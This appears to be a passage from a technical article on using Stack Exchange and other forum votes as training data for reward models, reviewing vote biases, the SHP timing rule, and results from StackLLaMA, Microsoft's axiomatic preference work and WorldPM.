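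Hugging Face's *Examples*, the library's current index, has 44 entries, and none uses Stack Exchange. Nearly half use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to one question and rewards each by how it compares with the others. The tasks include math problems, Sudoku, Wordle and database queries, where a program can often check the result. Several of the math examples use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or NuminaMath-TIR.

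Hugging Face's standard DPO example now trains Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on UltraFeedback. In that dataset, GPT-4 rated answers written by language models. An example for models that process images uses another preference dataset, RLAIF-V.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a shift in the field from PPO to DPO, and then to methods like GRPO whose rewards often come from automatic checks. The trainers that TRL's developers now promise to keep stable include those for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and DPO, but not PPO. Someone rebuilding StackLLaMA today would therefore find its first two stages better supported than its third.

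Torchtune's developers stopped active work on it in 2025. In *The future of torchtune*, ebsmothers promised critical fixes that year but no new features, and said that the team was building a successor. By the end of March 2026 the last release was 11 months old, according to Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries. The code is still public, and in *torchtune*, Obozov, Griot and colleagues (2026) describe built-in support for preference data in general. However, they ran their DPO speed tests on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's human-labeled conversations, and most of their other tests on Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers.

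## 2023 to 2026: what tests of vote-trained reward models found

Votes are good training data for a reward model only if answers with more votes are usually better. Before the paired dataset appeared, studies of Stack Exchange had given reasons to doubt that they are. Later tests of reward models trained on votes seem to conflict. Some models did barely better than guessing, while others came close to reward models trained on purpose-made data.

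### What besides quality affects votes

Stack Exchange sorts answers by votes by default, so an answer with an early lead moves up the page, where more readers see it. Its visible vote count may also persuade some of them to agree with it. These two effects are hard to tell apart because position and vote count change together.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, used instrumental variables, a method from economics, to separate the effects of an answer's position, its first votes and its author's reputation. To measure the effect of position, for example, the method needs a variable that changes an answer's position but cannot affect its votes in any other way, so any resulting difference in votes must be due to position. They found that ordinary regression had understated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated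 the effect of first votes, which reflects voters copying one another, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It had also understated the advantage of having an author with gold badges, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

An experiment in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) similarly found that moving an answer up one place could almost double the chance that people would choose it, depending on how many answers were visible.

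In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) studied how people choose answers in 250 Stack Exchange communities. According to the 2016 preprint, users rely more on simple cues as the number of answers grows, and askers seem to do so more than voters. Acceptance also appears to sway later voters. If so, the vote score counts acceptance twice, once as the extra point and again through the votes it attracts.

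Answers also go out of date. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected 52,177 answers with a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". A manual check found that about a quarter of these were false alarms. In 58.4 percent of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably obsolete from the start. Of the obsolete answers, 44.1 percent were accepted answers, and users updated only 20.5 percent. The study did not look at votes, but upvotes from years ago still count, so an outdated answer can easily keep a higher score than a newer and better one.

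The voters are not typical users either. Stanford warns on the page for its own vote-based dataset that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and the same is probably true of Stack Exchange. Stack Overflow also required reputation to vote, which favored experienced users, who may be better at spotting wrong answers but undervalue explanations that beginners need.

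### Checking which answer came first

That dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), has a simple remedy for early exposure. It consists of 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A pair is included only if the comment with the higher score appeared later than the other one, or at the same moment. If the later comment won despite having had less time to collect votes, extra exposure time cannot explain its lead. If the earlier comment won, exposure might be the reason, so the pair is left out. (One line on Stanford's page gives the rule the wrong way round, but the explanation and the field for the time difference both fit this version.)

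Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor with between 1 and 10 million pairs, adds data from Stack Exchange. In one example from the site for academics, someone asked what to say when an author asks whether you reviewed their paper. The first answer had 2 net votes, and another posted 6.4 hours later had 5. The pair qualifies only because the later answer has more votes.

The rule discards many pairs in which the early answer really was better. In the remaining pairs, the winner is almost always the later answer, so a model may learn to favor whatever is typical of late answers, such as references to earlier ones. The rule also doesn't remove the advantage of a famous author. Still, it deals with the most obvious bias and sacrifices only data, which Stack Exchange has plenty of.

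None of the four steps Hugging Face lists for the paired dataset compares posting times. Each row has only one date, so users who want to compare posting times have to go back to the data dump.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to correct the votes instead of discarding pairs. They model the chance that a vote is positive as

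$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1 + D}\right),$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ its share of positive votes so far, $L$ its relative length and $D$ its position on the page. The position term is $\beta/2$ for the top answer and $\beta/6$ for the fifth. Once they have fitted the model to the history of votes, they estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been in the same position with the same earlier votes. For example, if two answers each have three upvotes but one was always below the other, the lower one gets the higher quality estimate.

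In a test on real Stack Exchange answers, the corrected ranking matched GPT-4o's quality ratings more closely than the site's own ranking did. This is encouraging, although GPT-4o has its own biases. The method also requires the time of each vote and the answer's rank at that time, which the paired dataset does not record.

### A direct test of the StackLLaMA reward model

*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, from Microsoft Research, directly tested how much the biases matter once a model has trained on the votes, which none of these studies did. One of its tests used 17,622 pairs of answers written by WebGPT, a language model that searches the web. People had picked the better answer in each pair. Always choosing the longer answer matched their choices 56.7 percent of the time, and the StackLLaMA reward model matched them 56.1 percent of the time.

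A difference of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, so the reward model was about as good as counting words. The test was hard for the other models too. Microsoft's best model, which had 7 billion parameters and trained on several kinds of pairs besides votes, reached only 61.3 percent. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 76.5 percent, but it had trained on WebGPT data.

The researchers also trained a small model, with about 220 million parameters, on upvotes alone. It scored 51.1 percent on the WebGPT pairs. They then gave it held-out Stack Exchange questions, each with an average of 3.6 real answers and 40 answers to related questions, and checked how high it ranked the answer with the most votes.

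The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average across questions of 1 divided by the rank of the top-voted answer. If that answer comes first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 58.3 on a scale of 100. A random order of 44 answers would score about 10. The upvote-only model scored 31.2 and the StackLLaMA reward model 26.8.

This happens because vote data pairs two answers to the same question, so both are nearly always on topic. A model can learn to tell them apart by style or detail without checking whether either one fits the question, because the training loss never penalizes it for scoring an off-topic answer highly. The paired dataset rarely includes off-topic answers either, so it has the same problem.

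The researchers filled it by adding answers to related questions as losing examples. They picked highly voted answers more often, so that the off-topic answers would look as polished as the real ones and differ only in content. The score rose to 64.3. Most of that gain probably comes from recognizing relevance rather than judging quality better. A model that rejected every off-topic answer and then guessed among the real ones would score 61 on a question with three real answers and 52 on one with four.

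### Answers written by language models

The upvote-only model also gave low scores to answers from ChatGPT. It scored ChatGPT's answers lower than off-topic human ones when ChatGPT had relevant search results to work from. People, however, preferred ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the top-voted human ones 57 percent of the time.

*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* compared the models' choices between machine-written answers with those of human judges on 500 difficult research questions. The upvote-only model agreed with the judges 38.3 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It must have learned preferences from human posts that are often the opposite of the judges' preferences for machine-written text, because random errors in the votes would only pull agreement towards 50 percent. Differences in style are a likely reason, as the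 researchers also suspect.

This problem is a serious weakness in a reward model meant for RLHF. Adding off-topic answers made it slightly worse, lowering agreement to 34.2 percent. Agreement rose to 56.5 percent when the training data also included pairs of ChatGPT answers written with and without search results, and to 66.8 percent with all the added types of pairs.

The votes agreed with human judges more often than the model did. Judges preferred the top-voted answer to the worst-rated one for the same question in 79.1 percent of 134 pairs. Agreement would surely be lower for answers only one vote apart, but votes clearly contain information about quality.

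### WorldPM: more pairs and larger models

*WorldPM*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, gives a much more favorable picture. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They then tested it on sets of pairs made for evaluating reward models. The table shows the percentage of pairs it got right:

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct vs. incorrect answers | Chatbot Arena users' choices |
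|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, math site only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench both cover chat, reasoning or code, and safety. For comparison, ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored 89.8 on RewardBench but only 60.2 on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models.

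Reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes did better on every test than those trained on votes from the other two forums, and training on the math site alone worked about as well as training on the whole network. The math site's result is surprising because Stanford researchers found that models trained on one Reddit forum predict votes poorly in an unrelated one, though predicting a community's taste is a different task from telling a sound answer from a flawed one.

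According to the paper's summary, the size of the vote gap makes no difference, but the detailed results are less clear. On RewardBench, pairs separated by one or two votes gave a score of 79.9, compared with 84.2 to 85.5 for larger gaps. On RM-Bench, the smallest gaps gave a higher score (75.2) than the largest (71.1). No gap size was best overall, so there is no strong case for dropping the close pairs.

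The team then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs of its own collection. The results depended on the type of test:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent text with a factual error or an off-topic reply, all three models kept improving as they saw more pairs.
- On questions with a checkable answer, such as math and code, the smallest model failed to improve on any test. The 7-billion model improved on some, and the largest improved on all of them.
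- On tests of subjective preference, more pairs did not help any of the models.

### Length and subjective tests

Longer answers tend to get more votes, but early in training the *WorldPM* models relied too heavily on length. They got 82 percent of pairs right when the better answer was longer, but only 57 percent when it was shorter. A model that judged by length alone would have scored 100 and 0 percent, so the *WorldPM* models had already learned something else as well. With more training, accuracy rose steadily on pairs where the better answer was shorter and stayed about the same on the others.

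This fits what Anthropic researchers suspected in 2021, that the pairwise loss encourages models to rely on trivial cues, and it suggests that enough data can partly correct this. The StackLLaMA reward model was trained on only 100,000 pairs, less than 1 percent of what WorldPM used, so its training may have ended while length still dominated its scores.

The team suggests that a similar conflict over style explains the results on the subjective tests. As the models give less weight to length, they agree less with judges who like long answers. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion model overtook the 7-billion one on most of these tests. But style can be only part of the explanation, because more training data still brought no improvement. On HelpSteer2, a set with careful expert labels, the correction made almost no difference, and more data did not raise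 scores either.

Vote training was still useful as preparation for other data. After training on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model got 77.2 percent of a set of math pairs right if it had trained on votes first, and 69.9 percent if it had not. With 800,000 pairs from another collection instead, the gain from vote training on the same test shrank to 3.7 points. This matches preference model pre-training, where votes helped most when other data was scarce.

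### Are the disputed pairs noise?

The Qwen team had expected forum votes to be noisy, so it used a strong reward model, Qwen2.5-72B-RM, to score both answers in each pair and removed the pairs in which the answer with fewer votes scored higher. This filtering raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 on Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 on Stack Exchange data.

The researchers then trained a model only on Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected. It scored 15.8 on RewardBench when trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement and 20.3 when trained on the rest. Reversing its choices would have given scores of 84.2 and 79.7, close to that of a model trained on accepted pairs. *WorldPM* concludes that the rejected pairs are genuine human preferences in the opposite direction, and that filtering only teaches a model to imitate the filter.

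The second half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't support the first. Wrong labels would produce the same result, since a model trained on pairs with the better and worse answers swapped should learn to prefer worse answers. Random votes would also produce it. If every vote were a coin toss, the filter would reject the half of the pairs in which the vote disagreed with the strong reward model, and training on those pairs would teach a model the reverse of the strong model's preferences.

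The rejected pairs also made the model worse at recognizing correct answers. On questions with a checkable answer, it chose the correct one only 35 or 36 percent of the time. A difference in taste could explain a preference for shorter or blunter answers, but it doesn't explain a preference for wrong ones well. The small benefit from filtering is better evidence for the votes, because it shows that any mislabeled Stack Exchange pairs do little harm when mixed with the rest. Experts could judge a sample of the rejected pairs without seeing the votes, to find out whether the pairs are mislabeled or reflect differences in taste.

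In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to filtering with another reward model. They give every training pair a weight, train a reward model, and measure its loss on a small set of trusted pairs. They then calculate how a slight change in each weight would have affected that loss, adjust the weights and repeat. With 155,577 votes from Arena users and 6,796 trusted pairs on science, math and coding, this cut the loss on unseen pairs by 15 percent compared with equal weights. The votes were on machine-written answers, but the method should also work with votes on forum posts. It avoids copying another model's preferences because the trusted labels set the standard of quality, though someone has to supply those labels.

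### Why the results differ

The two main studies differ in their base models, how much data they used and what they tested. Microsoft's upvote-only model had 220 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the smallest WorldPM model, which learned nothing useful about checkable answers. Size alone doesn't explain the different results, because the StackLLaMA reward model had 7 billion parameters, like the model that scored 84.4 on RewardBench. But StackLLaMA started from an older language model, trained only small adapters and used an eighth as many pairs. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is impossible to say which mattered most.

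Differences between the tests also make the gap look larger than it is. *WorldPM* reached about 90 percent on OffsetBias, a set of pairs in which one answer reads well but is wrong or off topic. Microsoft's ranking test had 40 off-topic answers per question, so a model that scored each of them above the right answer 10 percent of the time would rank about four above it on average. If those errors were independent, the model's mean reciprocal rank would be at most 24, lower than the upvote-only model's 31.2. Real errors probably cluster on certain questions, so the comparison is rough, but a model can score low on the ranking test and still score high on pairs.

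The two studies largely agree on how well vote-trained reward models predict human choices between machine-written answers. Models trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted 62.8 percent of the Arena choices correctly in one study and between 51 and 56 percent of the WebGPT choices in the other. WorldPM found that training on millions more votes did not help.
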